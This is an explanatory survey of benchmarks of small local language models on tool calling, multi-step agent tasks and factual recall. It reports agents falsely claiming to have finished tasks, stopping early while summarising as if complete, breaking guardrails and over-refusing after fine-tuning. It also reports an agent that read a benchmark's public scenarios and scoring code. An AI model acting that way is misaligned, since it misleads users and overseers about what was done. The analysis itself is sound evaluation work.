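The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is the most widely used test of tool calls. For most single calls, its scorer splits the model's output into a function name and arguments and compares these with the accepted answers, without running the tool (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

The single-call categories differ in how many tools the model can choose from and how many calls the request needs. In the leaderboard's "parallel" categories, a request needs several independent calls at once, such as looking up the weather in two cities. "Live" requests come from real users, and the test's developers put together the others.

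Most published scores by category are for the previous generation of small models. In the table, the Qwen3-32B row comes from *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026), and the other rows come from *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (Taheri, Naaman and colleagues, 2026). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Live, one tool | Live, several tools | Curated, several tools | Curated, parallel | Curated, parallel with several tools |
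|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1 | 63.7 | 85.0 | 82.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.6 | 79.9 | 96.5 | 92.0 | 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 78.5 | 93.5 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| *Comparison:* Qwen3-32B | 88.0 | 80.7 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 91.5 |
| *Frontier:* Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.5 | 78.9 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| *Frontier:* GPT-5.2 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 77.5 |
| *Frontier:* Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.9 | 62.2 | 86.0 | 69.0 | 40.0 |

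Taheri and colleagues described the tools to the Gemma models in written instructions, but gave them to Qwen3 4B and the frontier systems in each model's built-in tool format. The Gemma rows are therefore not strictly comparable with the others. Qwen3 4B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both used their built-in formats, and their scores are within three points of each other in every column.

Qwen3 4B also beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. I doubt anyone who has used all three thinks it is the best assistant.

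More likely, strict scoring penalises some models for how they write a call. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 closed models on 309 single-turn requests from version 4 of the leaderboard. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 82%, while the three GPT-5.6 models, from 2026, scored 72% to 76%. When the GPT-5.6 models wrote their calls as Python code instead of the usual structured format, they scored 80% to 84%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85% in both formats.

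The margins of error are also four or five points, so scores in this range can't distinguish a good small model from a frontier system. The requests are public, so small models may have benefited from training on similar ones. Scores also depend on the programming language. On the simplest curated requests, Qwen3-32B scored 96% with Python functions and 62% with Java ones.

For newer models, most published figures are overall scores. Qwen reports 50.3 for Qwen3.5-4B and 66.1 for Qwen3.5-9B on version 4, and LLM Stats' *BFCL-V4* lists 68.5 for the 27B model and 72.9 for the 397B model. Overall scores include long conversations and other multi-step work, so they can be far lower than single-call scores. IBM's Granite 4.1 3B, for example, scored 87.0 on curated single calls, 76.5 on live ones and 23.0 on multi-turn conversations, for an overall score of 37.8, according to *TOUMAII* (2026). The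 16-point difference between Qwen's 4B and 9B models may therefore have little to do with single calls.

### What specialised training adds

A developer can also fine-tune a very small model, training it further on one set of tools. Google's FunctionGemma is a 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3 already adapted for tool calls. It scored 58% on Mobile Actions, a test of phone commands such as adding a contact or turning on the flashlight. After fine-tuning on commands of the same kind, it scored 85% on examples kept out of the training data.

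That is a large gain for a model this small, but it still gets roughly one command in seven wrong. The 85% applies only to these phone actions. Reaching the same accuracy with other tools, such as a thermostat and a music player, would probably require collecting examples for those tools and training the model again. Google recommends the model for applications with a defined set of actions, and suggests passing more complex requests to a larger model.

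Kovalenko and Redchych measured how much such gains shrink on unfamiliar tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on simulated office tasks, many of which need several calls. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on tasks like those in training, from 52% to 81% on new kinds of office tasks with distracting extra tools, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools not used in training.

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse. Public collections of training examples often contain stock refusals for cases where no tool fits. When Kovalenko and Redchych left these in, Qwen3-4B learned to refuse too often, and its score on curated BFCL calls fell from 88.0 to 31.4. Removing them brought the score back to 84.8, but the model became worse at declining requests that no tool could serve. Adding examples in which a tool almost fits restored its ability to decline. Similarly, in *TOUMAII*, training Granite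 4.1 3B on preferred tool calls raised its live score by about a point but cut its rate of correctly declining from 76% to between 66% and 69%.

An older comparison also suggests caution about specialised models. In *Which local model should I use for tool calling?* (2025), Docker tested 21 models on a simulated shopping cart and ranked them by F1, which combines the share of a model's calls that were valid with the share of expected calls that it made. Two models built for tool calling, xLAM 8B and Watt 8B, came last with 0.570 and 0.484, although Docker had found both families on the Berkeley leaderboard. The general-purpose Qwen3 14B scored 0.971, nearly matching GPT-4's 0.974, but took about 142 seconds per interaction, compared with 5 for GPT-4. Newer models have replaced nearly all of these, so the ranking is now mostly of historical interest.

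### ToolCall-15 and the two missing tasks

Hobbyists often cite a much smaller test, *ToolCall-15*, by the developer stevibe. According to its repository, the test has 15 fixed scenarios, three for each of five skills: choosing a tool, filling in arguments, chaining calls, making no call when no tool fits, and recovering from errors. Every model gets the same 12 simulated tools and up to eight turns. A pass earns two points and a partial pass earns one.

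The repository explains the method but doesn't list any results. OpenAgent's *Local LLM Tool Calling Benchmark*, an unsigned blog post, reports stevibe's results for the Qwen3.5 family. The 27B model passed all 15 scenarios, the 122B model passed 14, and the 35B and 397B models passed 13 each. The post concludes that mid-sized models are the most reliable at using tools.

In the scenario that caused much of the trouble, the model has to search for Iceland's population and calculate 2% of it. The simulated search returns 393,000, so the answer is 7,860. Qwen3.5-27B got this right. According to the post, the three larger models used a figure from memory instead of the search result. For the 35B model this was 332,000, which would give 6,640. This error is serious because the user would reasonably assume that the answer comes from the search. A test that scores only the search call would miss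 the error, since the call itself can be correct.

OpenAgent blames the mixture-of-experts design of the larger models, in which experts that store facts supposedly override those that handle tools. It offers no measurements to support this, and the difference in scores is too small to need an explanation. Both models took the same 15 scenarios, so only the two with different results can show which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of those two results would be as likely to favour one model as the other. The chance that both favour the same model is then

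2 × (1/2)² = 50%.

By the same calculation, a model with a perfect score would have to outscore the other model by six scenarios for the chance to fall below the usual 5% threshold. So 15 out of 15 is convincingly better than 9 out of 15, but not convincingly better than 13. A perfect score doesn't establish reliability, since a model that succeeds 82% of the time would still pass all 15 scenarios about once in twenty attempts.

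Repeating the test could easily change the order. ToolCall-15 sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but small numerical differences on the graphics card can still change the output. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) compared equivalent runs of the same open-weight models at almost zero temperature and found that between 22 and 147 of 800 BFCL conversations switched between pass and fail. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test with particle physics software, one local model passed between 13 and 16 tasks in each of five runs.

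Speed affects the results too. ToolCall-15 cuts off each request after 30 seconds by default, and OpenAgent reports that Qwen3.5-9B ran out of time on complex chains. At 55 tokens per second, the most an RTX 3090 could reach with a 17 GB model, the model can generate 1,650 tokens in 30 seconds, including any reasoning. A slower computer could therefore lower the same model's score.

The scenarios are also public. ProgramAsWeights' *tool calling* describes a system built around a 0.6B model that passed 14 of them, one more than the 397B model. The AI agent that built the system had read the scenarios and the scoring code, and the developers warn against treating the result as a general measure of accuracy. ToolCall-15 is useful for finding out how a particular model fails on a particular computer, because it saves a full record of every attempt. *Introducing Tool Eval Bench CLI* presents a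 better starting point for ranking models, with 63 scenarios and an option to repeat them.

### Which errors shrink with size

Calls that a program can't parse largely disappear by about 2 billion parameters in models with suitable training. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), a program could parse all but 22 of the 12,000 responses Qwen3-1.7B gave to prompts from a public collection. Larger models are also better at choosing among several tools and making several calls at once, at least at the lower end of the size range. Gemma 3 12B beat Gemma 3 4B by 15 points on live requests with several tools. Above that the gains are small, and Qwen3 4B and Qwen3-32B score within about a point of each other in every column of the BFCL table.

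Wrong arguments are a more persistent problem. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* also found invalid arguments in 10.4% of readable calls from the 1.7B model, 10.2% from the 4B, 12.0% from the 8B and 11.6% from the 14B. The researchers had filtered the calls first, so these are not error rates for ordinary use, but they show no sign of improvement with model size.

The least settled skill is deciding whether to call a tool at all. BFCL tests it with requests that none of the available tools can serve. Qwen3-32B correctly declined 80% of the curated requests and 73% of the live ones, an average of 77%. Granite 4.1 3B, which has about a tenth as many parameters, averaged 76%. Training matters as well as size. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an 8B model that nearly doubled its equally large predecessor's score on such requests after its developers added tool descriptions to training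 conversations in which no tool was called. *AuditKIT* (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen2.5 under the same conditions. The 14B model declined irrelevant requests more often than the 7B one, but with 100 questions per category the difference could be due to chance.

Frontier systems have the same weakness. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that leading models correctly declined 80.2% of the time on average, and that error rates among open models reached 37.5%. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 made unnecessary calls and skipped some necessary ones.

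A high score for declining irrelevant requests can also be misleading without the score for correct calls, because a model that never calls a tool would get 100%. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* includes an extreme case, a 32B model trained to prove theorems. It declined 96% of irrelevant requests but got 11% of simple Python calls right. After further training on 100 examples of tool use, it got 94% of the calls right but declined only 22% of the irrelevant requests.

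Needless calls often involve a tool that looks suitable. In an example from *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), a model that was asked about traffic laws in Texas called a tool that searches for lawsuits. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) describes a tool that looks up Nintendo Switch games and a user who asks about PlayStation games. The details of the request fit the tool's arguments, but the result would be useless. In most tests, the irrelevant tools' arguments don't fit the request either, which makes the mismatch easier to detect. Unsuitable tools whose arguments do fit are probably more common in a house with several similar devices than in the tests.

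Larger models seem to be steadier. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how often models called a tool when the researchers reworded the prompt. Between wordings, the rate varied by up to 37 percentage points for Qwen3 4B and 43 for Qwen3 8B, but by no more than 8 for the versions with 14 billion parameters or more. Steady behaviour can still be wrong, and larger models are not always steady. The rate for the older Qwen2.5-72B varied by at least 97 points.

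A harness can reject a call that is unreadable or missing an argument, but it can't detect a well-formed call that the user didn't want. Shahriar and Mastoi therefore recommend that the software prompt a person to confirm any action with serious consequences. A needless web search or weather lookup wastes only a few seconds.

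## Multi-step tool tasks in simulated environments

Moving a dentist's appointment takes several tool calls. An assistant has to find the appointment, look for free times, perhaps ask which one the user prefers, and then change the calendar. Later calls depend on the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. Researchers study such tasks in simulated environments, where software imitates a shop or an office and a second language model often simulates the customer. They usually call the model under test, together with its harness, an agent.

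On the best-known of these tests, small models score about as well as the frontier systems of early 2026, but those scores are averages over fairly short tasks. Every model does worse when it has to complete the same task several times in a row, and worse still on long tasks.

### How a simulated shop works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop and an airline, and many later tests borrow from its design. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent acts as customer service and is given the shop's written policy and tools for reading and changing the database. GPT-4 plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see.

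In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of the two, the customer prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. To pass, the agent has to:

1. find the customer's order and the prices of the alternatives
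2. notice that the policy rules out doing both
3. work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and tell the customer both figures
4. submit the return, with the refund going to the right credit card.

A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The return must be the only change, and the agent's messages must include both amounts. The wording of the conversation and the number of lookups don't affect the score, and there is no partial credit. This check is fast and objective, but it can miss policy violations. For example, an agent would still pass if it submitted the return without first getting the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires.

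Later versions are harder. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the customer has tools too, so the agent has to talk the customer through fixing a phone. *CAST* (2026) describes τ-trait, which adds customers with different personalities and a telehealth service. τ³-Banking requires the agent to find the rules in a large collection of documents. The best score in August 2026 was 51.3%, by the very large Qwen3.8-Max, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both τ²-bench's telecom tasks and τ³-Banking as legacy tests.

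### Average scores

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (*OpenJarvis*, 2026) ran local and frontier models on 100 retail and airline tasks and 40 telecom tasks. The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed over five runs.

| Model | Retail and airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 56.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.1 | 75.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 91.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 88.4 | 84.9 |
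| *Comparison:* Qwen3.5-35B | 90.2 | 83.1 |
| *Frontier:* Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| *Frontier:* GPT-5.4 | 89.2 | 100.0 |
| *Frontier:* Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.8 | 85.0 |

The two small models with more than 25 billion parameters match the frontier systems on the retail and airline tasks. On the telecom tasks, Qwen3.5-27B matches Gemini 3.1 Pro but scores well below GPT-5.4. Models that fit on a phone or a basic laptop do clearly worse. Training also matters a great deal. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B is nearly as large as Qwen3.5-9B but completed only 10.5% and 5.3% of the tasks.

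These figures probably overstate the small models' abilities somewhat. The retail and airline tasks have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train on similar ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also ran the small models at 8 or 16 bits per parameter, while most people at home use 4-bit versions.

*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) is closer to a home set-up. It tests models as the software behind a transit kiosk, and most of them ran on a single RTX 5090 graphics card at 4- to 8-bit precision. On the part of the test that a program can check, Qwen3.6-27B scored highest of the models tested, including GPT-5.4, with 93.6 points. The overall score of the Qwen3.5 models rose from 60.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 90.6 at 27 billion. A smart home can be set up much like a kiosk, to handle a narrow range of requests with a fixed set of tools.

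### Passing every time

An average of 88% doesn't tell a user whether the model will complete a particular task tomorrow. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that a model completes the same task in all of *k* attempts. If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

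pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With six successes in eight attempts, pass^3 is 20 ÷ 56, or 36%. The test's overall score is the average over all tasks. The similar-looking pass@k requires only one success.

GPT-4o, the best model in the original experiments, completed 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, pass^8 would have been 2%, so GPT-4o's failures were concentrated on certain tasks, and it completed some others nearly every time.

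The same pattern appears in small models. *T1-Bench* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) simulates bookings of flights, hotels, restaurants and other services, often several in one conversation. The last column below divides pass^3 by pass@3 to estimate how often a model completes a task in all three attempts, given that it completes it in at least one.

| Model | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Pass^3 ÷ pass@3 |
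|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 56.0% | 28.4% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 54.7% | 35.6% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 58.9% | 37.7% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 36.6% | 8.6% | 23% |
| *Comparison:* Gemma 4 31B | 61.3% | 41.1% | 67% |
| *Frontier:* Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 34.5% | 68% |
| *Frontier:* GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

To pass, an agent has to reproduce every tool call in a reference solution, with the same arguments and results, so a sensible booking made in a different way fails. Gemma 4 26B A4B also plays the customer, which may make the conversations easier for other Gemma models. For these reasons, the results don't show that a phone-sized Gemma model is a better booking agent than GPT-5.4.

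These problems affect the last column less because it compares each model with itself. The Gemma 4 models from E4B upwards are about as consistent as Claude Opus 4.6, but the smaller E2B is noticeably less consistent. Larger size doesn't guarantee consistency, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B passed all three attempts on fewer than a quarter of the tasks it passed at least once.

Frontier systems from the summer of 2026 had a similar ratio on *E-Bench* (2026), which requires exact changes to the data in simulated products. Kimi K3 scored 87.6% on pass@3 and 58.8% on pass^3, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.0% and 57.6%. Both models were inconsistent on roughly a third of the tasks they could do.

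Some failures recur on every attempt, so retrying doesn't help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether data analysis agents correctly choose whether to go ahead, stop or divert. On tasks where diverting was right, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 11%.

### Office work across many applications

In *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), the agent has to find its tools, whereas in τ-bench it can see them all from the start. *AutomationBench* simulates 47 web applications, including Gmail, Slack and Google Sheets, with about 500 operations between them. The agent has one tool that searches the documentation, returning five results at a time, and another that carries out an operation. Shepard and Salimans work at Zapier, a company that connects such applications, and based the tasks on its customers' workflows.

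In one task, a Zoom meeting overlaps with a calendar event. The agent has to look up the priority policy in a spreadsheet, decide which meeting takes priority, mark the other as rescheduled, and post a summary with both meetings' IDs in a Slack channel. The task's list of relevant operations also includes checking the inbox for emails that override the policy, so an agent that reads only the spreadsheet could follow the instructions carefully and still reschedule the wrong meeting.

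Zapier's own leaderboard gives no partial credit, and in April 2026 no frontier model passed 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% on the normal tasks but 97% on a set of simple workflows with explicit instructions. On the normal tasks, a hint sheet that named the right operations, but not the actual values, raised smaller models such as Haiku to between 80% and 100%. Removing irrelevant tools raised Haiku only to 3.8%. Haiku could carry out the steps once it had a plan, so the hard part was evidently working out what to do and where to look. Haiku isn't an open-weight model, but the same probably holds for local models. A user who writes "check the priority rules in the Meetings spreadsheet, then look for newer rules in my inbox" has already done much of this planning for the model.

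Artificial Analysis runs a version of this test, AutomationBench-AA, as part of its index. It divides nearly 12,000 checks on 657 tasks into objectives, which the agent must achieve, and guardrails, which it must not break. A guardrail might be that nobody outside the team receives an email. The score is the share of objectives completed, but a task scores zero if the agent breaks any guardrail.

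When AutomationBench-AA launched in July, Claude Fable 5 led with 48.6%, and the best open-weight model, the very large GLM-5.2, scored 27.8%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026). Every model broke some rules, and even Gemini 3.5 Flash, which broke the fewest, averaged almost one violation for every two tasks. Frontier systems have improved quickly since, and by late November Gemini 4 Neon led with 79.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*. It completed 94% of the objectives, so it lost about 15 points for breaking guardrails.

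Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and gpt-oss-20B have the fewest violations of all models, averaging 0.00 per task. This probably isn't a sign of good judgment, because all guardrails are intact when a task starts and an agent that changes nothing can't break one.

The closest evidence on very long tasks comes from a model slightly too large to count as small. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* lists a score of $463 on Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. The best model made $16,843.

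### How errors add up

Success rates multiply over the steps of a task, as they do over repeated attempts. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and a single error spoils the result, *n* steps succeed with probability *p*^*n*. The longest task that a model completes with probability *s* or better therefore has

*n* = ln *s* ÷ ln *p*

steps, rounded down.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Longest task with 90% success |
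|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 1 step |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 2 steps |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 105 steps |

A model that gets 99% of its steps right can handle tasks five times as long as one that gets 95% right. On the Berkeley leaderboard, where the margins of error are four or five points, the two would be hard to tell apart. A small model can therefore match a frontier system on single calls and still do much worse on long tasks.

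*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula and tests how well it describes real models. To measure execution alone, it uses a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, and adds it to a running total.

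Except for the two with 4 billion parameters, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models got the first turn right almost every time. Without intermediate reasoning, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Its accuracy must have dropped along the way, because it started well above the constant rate of about 95.5% per turn that would produce the same result. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

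**Errors can lead to more errors.** Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. They call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because a language model learns to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, and a wrong answer fits well after a series of wrong answers.

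Larger models handled long histories better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all earlier answers were correct. But their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. With intermediate reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing old turns from the context also helped, while telling the model to check its work helped only partly.

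This matters at home because people often turn reasoning off to get faster answers. On the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, which consists largely of multi-step tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scores 20 at its highest effort and 10 without reasoning. On the August version, its score fell proportionally much less, from 52 to 35. But at the highest effort, the model takes almost 29 minutes on an average index task when running at 64 tokens per second, and an older home graphics card would run it more slowly.

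Adding up numbers is a much simpler task than managing a calendar, and the models in this experiment are now old. Sinha and colleagues also counted any error as final, while a real agent can sometimes notice a mistake and undo it. However, they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including a simulated web shop.

Assuming that steps succeed independently can underestimate how often a model completes a whole task, because real tasks differ in difficulty. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models in conversations with three requests each. The first request is deliberately vague, such as asking when "a big game" is, and the agent has to find out which sport and team the user means. The best model handled 69.6% of individual requests. If the requests were independent, it would complete 34% of conversations, but it completed 39.8% because requests in the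 same conversation tended to be similarly difficult.

All nine models, including Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 4.8, did worse on both follow-up requests than on the opening one. The models may have lost track of earlier details, or the follow-ups may have been harder, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

So *p*^*n* is a useful first estimate, but it can be too high or too low. Self-conditioning makes long tasks harder than the estimate implies, while recovery from mistakes and clusters of easy tasks make them easier.

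### A test on a consumer graphics card

Most of these results come from hosted models or from versions too large for a home computer. *Multi-Turn Tool Loop* (2026), one person's test from April, used the 4-bit files that people actually download and ran three models on an RTX 5090 with reasoning switched off. Each model attempted 26 scenarios, most with two steps, three times each. A run passes only if every step is right.

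| Category (number of scenarios) | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | *Comparison:* Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple chains of calls (8) | 83% | 88% | 100% |
| Recovering from errors (5) | 100% | 80% | 87% |
| Choosing between actions based on a result (5) | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Gathering from several sources (4) | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Knowing when to stop or ask (4) | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| **All 78 runs** | **71.8%** | **76.9%** | **70.5%** |

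The overall scores don't show which model is best. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is only five runs, or fewer than two scenarios. Sampling error could explain that gap even with 78 independent runs per model, and these runs were far from independent. The software always picked the most probable token, so repeated runs of a scenario nearly always had the same result. A model passed a scenario on some attempts and failed it on others in only three cases. The test is therefore closer to 26 observations per model, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

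The scores by category are even less certain. Gemma's 25% for gathering information from several sources means that it passed one scenario out of four. But all three models passed 12 of the 26 scenarios every time. These included two- and three-step jobs that people might well want done at home, such as searching the web and emailing the results, doing a calculation and acting on it, and turning to the web when a search of stored notes found nothing.

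The models had the most trouble gathering information from several sources (they passed 18 of 36 runs) and choosing between actions based on a result (24 of 45). All three could compare a calculated value with a threshold and then either send an email or store a note, but they failed every time the right action depended on whether a search of the user's personal records had found anything. Only Qwen3.6-27B could check whether a note existed and then update it or create one. For an automation such as "if the window is open, turn off the heating", it would be safer to put the condition in ordinary code and leave the model to interpret the request.

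A newer model can also fail where its predecessor succeeded. Qwen3.6-27B never passed the scenario in which a tool returns an error and the model has to try a different approach, although Qwen3.5-27B passed it every time. It also failed the task of looking something up in the user's records and storing a note about it, which both other models completed. Anyone who relies on a local model for certain tasks should retest those tasks before switching to a new version.

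### The failures that keep coming back

**False claims of success.** The most troublesome failure for a user is when the model confidently reports that it has finished a task but hasn't. In *AutomationBench*, 72% of Claude Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's ended this way. These were the frontier systems of April 2026, and there is no reason to expect small models to report their failures more accurately. A harness can guard against this by rereading the calendar or the device's state after the model finishes, which is essentially how the simulated environments score a task.

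In *AutomationBench*, frontier models often stopped early on tasks that involved a list. Given twelve emails, for example, they would handle some and then write a summary as if they had handled all twelve. Artificial Analysis saw signs of the same behavior in Grok 4.3, which took the fewest turns per task but scored below models that kept working longer. GPT-4o also stopped early in 2024, when a customer wanted the address corrected on all orders and the model checked only one. Small models have trouble ending tasks too. In the April test, all three failed every run of a scenario that required them to finish a task, report the result and stop.

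**Losing a constraint.** Frontier models in *AutomationBench* also paraphrased text they were supposed to include word for word, or left out required details. Yao and colleagues analyzed 36 failures by GPT-4o. A quarter came from wrong decisions, such as overlooking a rule in the policy, and about a fifth from completing only part of a request. Most of the others involved a wrong argument or wrong information. Arguments remain a weak point for models of all sizes. In *T1-Bench*, Gemma 4 E2B and Claude Opus 4.6 both made about 95% of the expected tool calls but supplied only 86% and 88% of the expected arguments.

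**Repeated and omitted calls.** *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) tested six models, none of them small. It reports that strong models mostly fail by omitting a necessary call, while weaker ones more often repeat calls or choose the wrong tool, although missing calls also made up 55 to 57% of the failures of gpt-oss-120B, one of the lowest-scoring models. Calls made in the wrong order accounted for at most 4.4% of failures. The performance of all six models dropped sharply as conversations got longer.

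Small models often recover from tool errors, at least in short tasks. Qwen3.5-27B passed all 15 error-recovery runs in the April test. Gemma 4 31B handled four of the five kinds of error every time, but usually failed when a web search stopped working and it had to find an alternative. Frontier models have a related weakness. In *AutomationBench*, they often gave up when a general search found nothing, or assumed that customer records were in a sales database when they were in a spreadsheet.

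## Factual questions answered from memory

A local model may skip a search it should run or ignore the result, as some models did with Iceland's population in ToolCall-15. Its answer then depends on what it retained from training. On a current test of expert-level questions, Qwen3.8-27B answers about one in six correctly from memory, while the best frontier system answers almost four in five. Much of this gap comes from size, because a model with fewer parameters holds fewer facts. Whether a model declines to answer when it lacks a fact depends much more on training. Gemma 4 26B A4B has about as much factual knowledge as Qwen3.8-27B but gives three times as many false answers.

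### How many facts fit into the parameters

Most models store facts in the same parameters as grammar and skills such as arithmetic, although Qwen4's lookup table is close to a separate store for facts. Better training can pack skills into fewer parameters, but it can't do the same for a fact with no pattern behind it. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year an institution was founded. If it could be any year from 1500 to 2025, there are about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits.

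To measure how many bits a model can hold, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled sets of facts, each with three parts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter took up only 8 bits of memory. At that rate, a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B could hold

27 billion × 2 bits = 54 billion bits, or 6.75 GB.

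Gemma 4 E2B, with 5.1 billion parameters, could hold about a fifth as much.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters on random data. Since random data has no patterns to learn, a model can predict it only by memorising it. As they added more data, the amount each model memorised levelled off, and they took that level as its capacity.

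Morris and colleagues' figure measures how much meaningless data a model can memorise, while Allen-Zhu and Li's measures how many facts it can retrieve and use in other tasks. Multiplying 27 billion by 3.6 therefore doesn't give the model's factual knowledge, because a useful fact, unlike a random string, has to come up when someone asks for it in their own words. Measured capacity also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models memorising random labels stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. In all three experiments, however, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

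Capacity is also a poor guide to how many facts a model has learned. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But Li cites another estimate, by Lu and colleagues, that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, even with 100 passes through the data. The two estimates cover different collections of facts, so they don't directly contradict each other. Lu and colleagues also found that repetition greatly increases how many facts a model retains. Ordinary training data repeats famous facts thousands of times and obscure ones only a few times, so a model can fail to learn an obscure fact even if it has the capacity to store it.

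### Common facts and rare ones

Li's test has 1,400 questions, sorted into seven tiers by how obscure the facts are. GPT-5 wrote most of the questions in the two easiest tiers, but it could not reliably write harder ones because its questions are limited to facts it can recall. The harder questions come mainly from Wikidata, which supplied facts such as founding years, and from the publication records of computer scientists. Li left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning.

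Within each tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models get larger:

accuracy = *L* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(log *N* − *m*))),

where *N* is the number of parameters, *L* is the highest accuracy that models reach in the tier, *k* is the steepness of the curve, and *m* marks the size at which accuracy is half of *L*. For rarer facts, the curve starts to rise at a larger size. A small model can therefore do well on common facts and still get almost nothing right in the rarest tiers. Averaged over all tiers, the curves form roughly a straight line, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of percentage points.

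Across 93 open-weight models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, this line accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters. Gemma 4 26B A4B should therefore answer factual questions about as accurately as a dense model of similar total size.

Newer models of the same size did hardly any better on Li's questions. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If factual recall had improved as fast as reasoning has, the gain would have been about ten times as large. Small models therefore lag much further behind on rare facts than the eight to ten months that composite indexes suggested in early 2026. Someone who needs more of these facts from a local model would do better to choose a larger model or connect it to a source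 of information.

Li's selection of questions probably makes the pattern look somewhat neater than it is. Li removed a question as ambiguous if a stronger reference model got it wrong and a weaker one got it right, but some of those questions may have been clear exceptions to the rule that larger models know more. Still, a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues, which Li cites, also supports the rule. It found an almost perfect straight-line relationship between accuracy on rare facts and the logarithm of model size within one family of models.

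### Why models guess

Limited knowledge alone doesn't explain why a model invents an answer instead of saying it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing both encourage guessing.

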